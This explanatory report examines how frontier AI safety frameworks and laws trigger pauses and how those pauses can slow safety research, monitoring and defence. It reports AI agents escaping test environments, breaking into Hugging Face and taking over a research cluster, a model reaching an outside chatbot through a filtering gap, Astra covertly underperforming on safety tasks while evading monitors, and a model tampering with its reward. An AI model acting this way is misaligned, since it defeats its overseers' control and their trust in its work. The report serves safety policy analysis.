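# When Automatic Responses to AI Danger Thresholds Weaken Safety Research, Monitoring and Defence

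## What is a tripwire response, and how can it weaken a safeguard?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on what they will do as those models become more dangerous. In its framework, a company names abilities that would worry it, such as skill at breaking into well-defended computer systems, and promises to add protections, hold back the release or stop training if a model acquires them. These responses are meant to lower the risk of a disaster, but they can also interrupt other work that lowers the same risk, such as research into making models safe, or work by people who use the models to find security holes and then repair them.

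OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into this problem in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments, and experiments on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) had priority.

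### Tripwires, responses and safeguards

A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that triggers a response. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop the idea, uses the word for AI capabilities that could pose serious catastrophic risks and would therefore call for strong and possibly costly protections. One of his candidates is the ability to coach someone without expert training through making and using a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. An incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, can also serve as a tripwire.

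A tripwire response is the action that follows when a model reaches a danger threshold. A pause stops training, testing or internal use of the model. A deployment halt prevents its release or withdraws it if it is already released, and an access cutoff ends its use by particular people, organisations or countries. The mildest response is a demand for stronger protections. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer whose model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction will tighten security, control how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time. Such demands are also the most common response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve included protections for deployed models, nine included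 conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Even the mild response can become a harsh one, because the developer has to wait if the protections are not ready when the model is.

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of a disaster or the harm it would do. A tripwire response is therefore a safeguard, but it can interfere with others, namely safety research, monitoring, and defender capacity, which is the ability of those who protect computer systems to find and fix weaknesses and respond to attacks. A model can be dangerous and also help protect against danger. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so a company that stops its models may lose some of its defences.

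A response can be triggered when the danger is absent or too small to justify it (a false trip), or not triggered when the danger is real (a missed trip). Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which of these happened, if either did. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched on stricter protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it said this was partly because laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

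### How automatic is the response?

The word "automatic" covers quite different arrangements, and OpenAI's practice in 2026 offers an example of each.

The strictest tripwire responses take effect without anyone deciding to use them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a very small-scale example in Astra's public release, which works one task at a time. A system of classifiers, programs that check the model's reasoning and actions, automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action before the model continues, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

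Inside OpenAI, a looser rule applies in which the response follows unless someone justifies an exception. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. People still make the decision, but the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

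In a discretionary response, the people in charge decide what to do when the event occurs. The August pause involved more discretion than it may seem. OpenAI had written the threshold into its framework beforehand, but its staff had to judge from preliminary tests and expert opinion whether Astra might have reached it. The company then chose what to stop, and let work continue if it already met the new controls. A response can therefore be partly fixed and partly discretionary, so it helps to ask separately who decides that a model has crossed the threshold and who decides what stops.

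The distinction also limits what the cases can prove. If managers improvise a pause and it delays safety research, that is good evidence about the effects of a pause that broad, which a fixed rule could also trigger, but not evidence that setting a rule in advance caused the delay.

### Where if-then commitments came from

Most tripwires in AI policy are if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay until they are. The idea took shape in 2023. Anthropic (2023) put its first Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September, committing itself to pause or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its safety procedures. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, with the framework behind the policy. A week later ARC Evals explained the general scheme in *Responsible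 Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Karnofsky presented it to a wider policy audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), noting that the term came from an earlier paper. Such commitments appealed partly because people could support them while disagreeing about the danger. Those who expected dangerous models soon could count on protections soon, while those who thought the danger remote would be accepting little more than a programme of tests. Supporters also hoped that public commitments would make companies build protections early, and that governments could later turn the practices that worked into law.

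METR saw from the start that such a policy might increase risk, because cautious developers could slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. Its remedy was an escape clause, which lets a developer set the rule aside under conditions written in advance. A developer could carry on if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR also worried about tests that would constantly give false alarms. Both concerns are about who slows down and how often, but a response can also do damage by weakening the safeguards themselves.

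### Four routes to harm

**Protective work stops.** Safety researchers need capable models to experiment on, so a pause on all use of a model also stops their experiments. Anthropic has argued that the damage can outlast the pause. In its 2026 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it warned that if one developer paused while others continued, responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic made this argument while giving up its own commitment to pause, which is a reason to look for support from other sources.

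**The developer loses information.** A developer learns what a model can do by testing it and how it behaves by watching it in use, and a broad enough pause stops both. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff said in early August 2026 that the company was slowing down testing while it upgraded its security. The slowdown came just when OpenAI needed to find out how dangerous Astra was.

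**A cutoff hurts defenders more than attackers.** A hospital's security team will normally respect it, while a criminal may have a stolen account or another model. Defenders can be held up even without a cutoff. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It also planned to open the most advanced security functions to only a small group of testers at first.

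**People avoid or game the trigger.** If crossing a threshold would seriously harm a company, its staff have a reason to delay the test that might reveal the crossing, or to interpret its result favourably. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because the old policy would otherwise have required the company to pause or slow down alone. He did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls.

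This last kind of pressure can distort a company's judgement for years before any tripwire goes off, so counting pauses and cutoffs would not reveal it. Karnofsky also mentioned that safety-minded employees often do the work these policies create, and that compliance may draw them away from what should be their top priorities.

### Comparing the alternatives

A response that weakens a safeguard may still be the right one. Stopping a model that was about to break into other people's computers, for example, may be worth losing a month of safety research. Judging a response requires comparing the total risk with that response, with no response, and with a narrower response that lets more of the protective work continue. The total must include the risk from other developers' models, since a pause at one company does not stop its rivals.

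Karnofsky proposed part of this test in 2024. He wrote that, in principle, the reduction in expected damage from a model's protections should outweigh their downsides, including any delay or restriction of the model's beneficial uses. He called this a high bar. Safety research and defence are among those beneficial uses, so losing them counts as a downside. But his test compares the protections with having none, so a response can pass even when a smaller one would have done better. The form of a pause matters for the same reason. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn, was enforced unevenly, and had no effect on progress in hardware and algorithms.

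Some invented numbers show how the three situations can differ. Suppose that a dangerous model, left running, has a 10 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A complete pause cuts this to 2 in 1,000, but it also interrupts the monitoring of other models, which adds 3 in 1,000, for a total of 5. A narrower pause that lets the monitoring continue leaves the model's own risk at 4 in 1,000 and adds no other risk. The complete pause is then far better than doing nothing but slightly worse than the narrower one. If the work that the narrower pause lets continue is itself risky, and brings that pause's total to 7, the complete pause is the best of the three options, even though it interrupts monitoring.

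This assumes that the danger is real. When it is not, the response brings no benefit, and the loss to the safeguard remains. Write *p* for the probability that the danger is real when the tripwire goes off, *B* for the risk that the response then removes, and *H* for the risk that it adds in either case by weakening safeguards. On average the response beats inaction if

*p* × *B* > *H*.

For the complete pause in the example, *B* is 8 and *H* is 3, so it lowers risk on average only if *p* is above 3/8, or about 38%. For the first version of the narrower pause, *H* is 0, so it lowers risk on average at any *p* above zero, ignoring its commercial cost. The less a developer can trust its tests, the more it matters that the response doesn't weaken the safeguards.

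Putting real numbers into such a comparison is much harder. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) mathematically models full-speed development, a pause, and a shift of computing power towards safety research. It assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and 40% with a twelve-month pause at the outset, then sets the productivity of safety research to the value that makes the pause achieve that reduction. This implies that the benefit comes from safety work continuing while other development stops, so a pause that also stopped safety work would lose much of the benefit.

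## What do companies and laws require when a threshold is crossed?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this promise, which had been in its frontier safety framework for more than two years. Under most of the texts that now apply to the leading developers, crossing a threshold first raises the question of whether the model's protections are good enough, and a stop follows only if the case for them fails.

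### Anthropic's old promise

The promise left two Anthropic executives some discretion, although Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a binary trigger. If a model crossed a threshold before the required protections were ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures would do, Anthropic was to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the worry was theft, delete its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Deleting the weights would have ended all safety research on that model. Anthropic was also to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security had caught up.

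Anthropic had also been removing automatic parts from the policy since October 2024. In the first version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger protections directly. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that abilities at that level did not need the stronger protections, so by its own later judgement the original threshold would have triggered them unnecessarily.

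The first version also set a fixed timetable, with a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had improved the tests. It found that the timetable pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and it changed the interval to six months. The stakes were low, but this is a documented case of a fixed rule hindering the safety work it was meant to secure.

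Version 2.2 made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first switched on these stricter protections. Its only change was to remove sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past its safeguards.

### What replaced it

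Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason, which critics dispute, was that one developer cannot control the total risk. For each threshold, a table now lists the company's plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in the next. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do, but it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

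Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research, for now only AI research. It has no threshold for hacking, the ability that led OpenAI to pause work on Astra.

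Anthropic keeps changing the wording of its thresholds. In version 3.0, the higher weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of May 2026, a model must be able to substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity now holds such projects back, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. The new threshold requires a more capable model but less damage, so it is hard to call it stricter or looser overall.

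When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to share recommendations on detecting such threats with policymakers. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably take security around level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. Neither Anthropic's plan nor its industry recommendation mentions a pause.

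Anthropic's planned response to crossing the threshold for automated AI research would strengthen a safeguard. The company would collect logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Anthropic's remaining promise to stop is in Appendix A, and it depends on how close its competitors are. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the model is no safer.

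In the opposite situation, where Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained, it also commits to delaying its own model until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

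These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Appendix A requires no delay in that case, although Anthropic considered something like it likely enough to rewrite its policy around it. When Appendix A does require a delay, it doesn't exempt safety research. Managers could rely on the words "as needed" to continue that research, but they would have to choose to.

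The firmest duties in version 3.4 concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses sabotage or research-automation risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. An outside reviewer must examine any risk report on a highly capable model if Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development and deployment go ahead. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors.

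Anthropic can also pause when no rule requires it, as version 3.1 makes clear, and it has done so. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced both steps in an essay that called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he nevertheless argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

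Amodei's other announcement was closer to a tripwire response. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz reported that the company regards the wait as experimental. The restriction covers only capability research, so staff can study and test the new model during the wait. Of all Anthropic's commitments to delay, this one most clearly exempts safety work.

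### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

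A model at the High level needs adequate protections before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, since it could do damage from inside the company before any customer has access. OpenAI therefore had to guard against both outsiders using Astra for attacks and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions.

The framework's April 2025 version also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified protections and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the leadership. OpenAI therefore controls both when the halt starts and when it ends. The requirement has no exception for safety research, which would matter a great deal if "further development" included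 experiments on the model's alignment.

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, but only if OpenAI judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, by contrast, the duty to delay arises only when competitors are far behind or careful.

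Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical level. In the breach, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks after the report, OpenAI was still using the old definition when it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

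In November, OpenAI described more specific controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dividing them by whether they apply to research, internal use or customer use. Training takes place in environments with no internet connection. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

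Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". Under the third version, from September 2025, the company tests whether a model is approaching such a level in areas including weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the company cannot release the model publicly until a governance body approves the case. For the AI research levels, large-scale internal use also requires a safety case. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers do something similar.

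### What the law makes binding

All of these frameworks began as voluntary documents. Several recent state laws now require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough. The most important of these laws is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that covers how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections they apply, and how they review those protections before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

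SB 53 can make a developer's voluntary promises enforceable, although it does not directly require a pause. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so skipping a pause included in the framework could break the law. The developer may still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure therefore has a reason to promise less.

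Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states that the company handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. One of these, described in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers hacking and harmful manipulation as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The delays in Appendix A may therefore have less legal force than if Anthropic had put them in a compliance framework.

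New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

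The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories define in advance how much risk they will accept from their most advanced models. They may proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise they must first take suitable measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Although the duty to hold back is clear, each developer sets its own standard and judges whether its model meets it.

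The European Commission can back up the code with a power that does not depend on the developer's judgement. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and where necessary it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to decide to use this power, because crossing a capability threshold does not trigger it.

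### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a comparable power, letting a new regulator in the Commerce Department block a model it found dangerous. None had become law by early December 2026, when the publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposals differ in what happens before the regulator decides.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing. Because the requirement applies to release, safety researchers inside the company could keep using the model, but outside defenders would have to wait. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes power to block models but no binding federal safety standards, which would leave much to the regulator's judgement.

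The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would intervene further in development by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and allowing the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could delay safety research if it restricted all work on a model, but might not if it applied only to capability research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

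### How many responses are automatic?

The table compares texts that companies have adopted or legislatures have passed. Its last column covers exemptions from the stop itself. Several companies also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for others. For example, Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. Trusted access helps defenders only until the company withdraws the model.

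| Text | Trigger | Response | Who decides | What ends it | Exempt from the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Model needs protections that are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion of weights or a training pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Required protections in place | No general exemption |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, Appendix A | Highly capable model, with rivals far behind or all careful | Delay "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Strong safety argument, loss of lead, or protections that match rivals' | None stated |
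| Anthropic, 14-day wait | End of training for a model that advances the frontier | No use in capability research | Anthropic | 14 days pass | Safety research and testing fall outside it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical capability | Halt to development until a standard exists; protections during development and before release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Adequate standard and protections | None stated |
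| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability level | No release without an approved safety case | Governance body | Approval | None stated |
| California, SB 53 | Size of developer; serious incident | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Developer; attorney general enforces | No halt to end | Not applicable |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Size of developer; safety incident | Similar to California's | Developer; state enforces | No halt to end | Not applicable |
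| EU code of practice | Risk not acceptable | Do not proceed; restrict or withdraw if necessary | Developer; Commission can intervene | Acceptable risk | None stated |

Only two of the responses described so far are automatic in the strict sense that nobody has to decide anything, and both are OpenAI's. One stops a training job when a model reaches the internet, and the other monitors the released version of Astra and halts suspicious tasks. Each interrupts a single piece of work and leaves the model's other uses running. The 35-second stop isn't automatic in this sense because a person has to order it.

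Under every text in the table, a whole model is stopped only after a human judgement. Somebody has to conclude that the model has reached the Critical level, that its risk is unacceptable or that competitors are far behind. Even the 14-day wait, which ends automatically, starts only when Anthropic decides that a model advances the frontier. Once the judgement has been made, some of the texts make stopping the default. OpenAI's halt continues until a standard exists, Google DeepMind's model stays unreleased until a governance body approves the safety case, and under the EU code a developer may not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable. In these cases, continuing the delay requires no further decision, but making an exception for safety research or defence does.

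## Can a research pause delay safety work?

Safety experiments use the same models as other AI research, and usually the same computers and engineers. Pausing a model or shutting down a computing cluster can therefore stop safety experiments too, unless someone exempts them.

How much safety research a halt stops depends on how the developer defines it. If the halt covers one model, researchers can't study that model but can keep studying older ones. If it covers a kind of activity, such as every run in which a model executes code, it affects all models. This most restricts research into AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, because an agent without tools has few chances to show the misbehaviour researchers want to study. In either case, researchers can still read transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI used both kinds of halt in the summer of 2026.

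### From the July shutdown to Astra's release

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym, a test in which models must turn software flaws into working attacks. The models taking it had escaped their isolated environments, broken into Hugging Face and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research environment for model-written code from outside networks. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it.

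OpenAI took its broadest step straight after the incident, when it paused all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

These steps were ad hoc, since no finding about a threshold had triggered them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had an incident response plan, but started writing clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart only afterwards.

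OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This pause was ad hoc as well, and OpenAI used it to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a preliminary finding that Astra might have reached the framework's threshold. Axios reported that the framework required the resulting slowdown. Forlini (2026) went further in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writing that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. But OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had reached it, and did not stop all work on the model. OpenAI also chose to apply its strictest security standard to all other hacking-related work, on any model, which would have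 covered research on defence as well as attack.

On 18 August many of these workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, it was still holding back some small experimental runs. It released Astra later that month.

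The framework required stronger protections for Astra and a halt until OpenAI had specified them. OpenAI's managers decided the rest as they went along, including that safety and alignment work would move to the new environments first.

A second pause began in late September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model had used a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. The pause stopped some safety work because it explicitly covered evaluations. It lasted about four weeks, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October.

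### What OpenAI gained, and what it lost

The gains are fairly well documented. High-risk code written by models must now run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the machine and another around the cluster. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to evaluations like the one that went wrong. It estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. In a test modelled on the incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure, while the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of runs. Some of that improvement came from alignment work that began before the pause.

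OpenAI has acknowledged that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", a phrase that covers everything from alignment experiments to work on making models more capable. It has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how much time its safety teams lost.

The best evidence of a specific loss comes from the outside investigation of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and an archive of the message board the agents had used to coordinate the attack, but did not let them run the model that had done most of the attacking. It told them that its own researchers had no access either, because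 it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted it from research use.

The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done and thought, but they couldn't change one detail of the situation and see whether the agents would do it again. Anthropic, which had incidents of its own in the same months, is using that method. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes rerunning the models with targeted changes to their environment and inspecting their internal state to find out whether they knew they were on the real internet. Nobody can do this with OpenAI's model, the one that offers the most to learn from, while it stays locked away.

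I would be wrong to blame all the gaps on the quarantine, though.

 

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI beforehand to leave out several questions, including whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They were also short of time and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using about $400,000 of computing credits. Sol missed data, and its readings sometimes favoured the agents. Cutting off access to a model that has just broken into another company is also easy to defend. OpenAI still has the weights, so it could reopen the model for study in a secure environment, and the pause would then only delay the research.

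### How much safety research needs the strongest models?

A pause on the newest model delays safety work less if an older one can do the same job. That depends partly on whether researchers want to study the model or use it as an assistant.

Some failures first appear in new models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. The pause helped only because people had already used the model. A rule that stopped all internal use beforehand would have left those failures undiscovered.

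Once researchers know what to look for, they can often reproduce a failure in a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model, which is less capable than its Mythos models, on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic could have run this experiment during a pause on its strongest models. However, some of the simulated scenarios came from real incidents, including the one at OpenAI, so the work still depended on somebody having run the more dangerous models.

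Containment tests are harder to run with a weaker model as a substitute. A weak model's failure to escape from a virtual machine is little evidence that a stronger one would also fail. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A pause with no exception for such work would have made it harder to establish that training could safely resume.

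The strongest models have a mixed record as research assistants. The best evidence in their favour comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reduced all ten. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents were repairing small, openly available models, so a pause on frontier models would have taken away the agents while leaving the flawed models available.

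*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a problem with such assistants. OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, though that doesn't mean it is better than Astra at safety research. Astra's underperformance does mean that losing it would set safety teams back less than its general abilities suggest. However, OpenAI could discover the problem only by letting Astra do safety research.

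Choosing which research to do is harder still for the models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, luck alone could easily move the score by five points in either direction. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

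The results are consistent with each other if a strong model is more useful when it can easily check its progress. Chen Yueh-Han's agents could measure failures, so they could try many fixes and keep the ones that worked. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. A pause therefore threatens large-scale experiments with measurable goals more than it threatens planning and judgement, which people still do better than models. It also harms studies of the newest models' behaviour more than it harms work that an older model can support.

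### The pauses on gain-of-function research

Virologists had a longer pause in gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus a new ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. They may do this to learn which natural strains to watch for, or to develop vaccines and drugs. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The decision was ad hoc, but it worked much like a broad tripwire response.

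The pause applied to projects that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It still allowed tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have that effect. An agency head could exempt a project urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

The pause was defined by a project's likely result, so it covered some work on countermeasures. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina was adapting the virus to infect them in order to test vaccines and drugs. Adapting a virus in this way makes it cause worse disease in a mammal, which meant the pause applied even though the work's purpose was protective. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, exempted MERS projects of this kind after about two months.

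Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half of the projects could resume, but only after the researchers had stopped work and argued for an exception.

The effect on vaccines and drugs is much less clear. In January 2020 Baric and his colleagues published tests of the antiviral drug remdesivir in mice infected with an adapted MERS virus, which suggests that the exempted work was useful. The tests don't show that the two-month delay in 2014 held up any treatment, and nobody seems to have systematically counted delayed countermeasures. Critics of gain-of-function research, such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, argued that safer methods could provide much of the same knowledge. If they were right, some of the halted projects had good substitutes,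 just as some AI safety experiments can use an older model.

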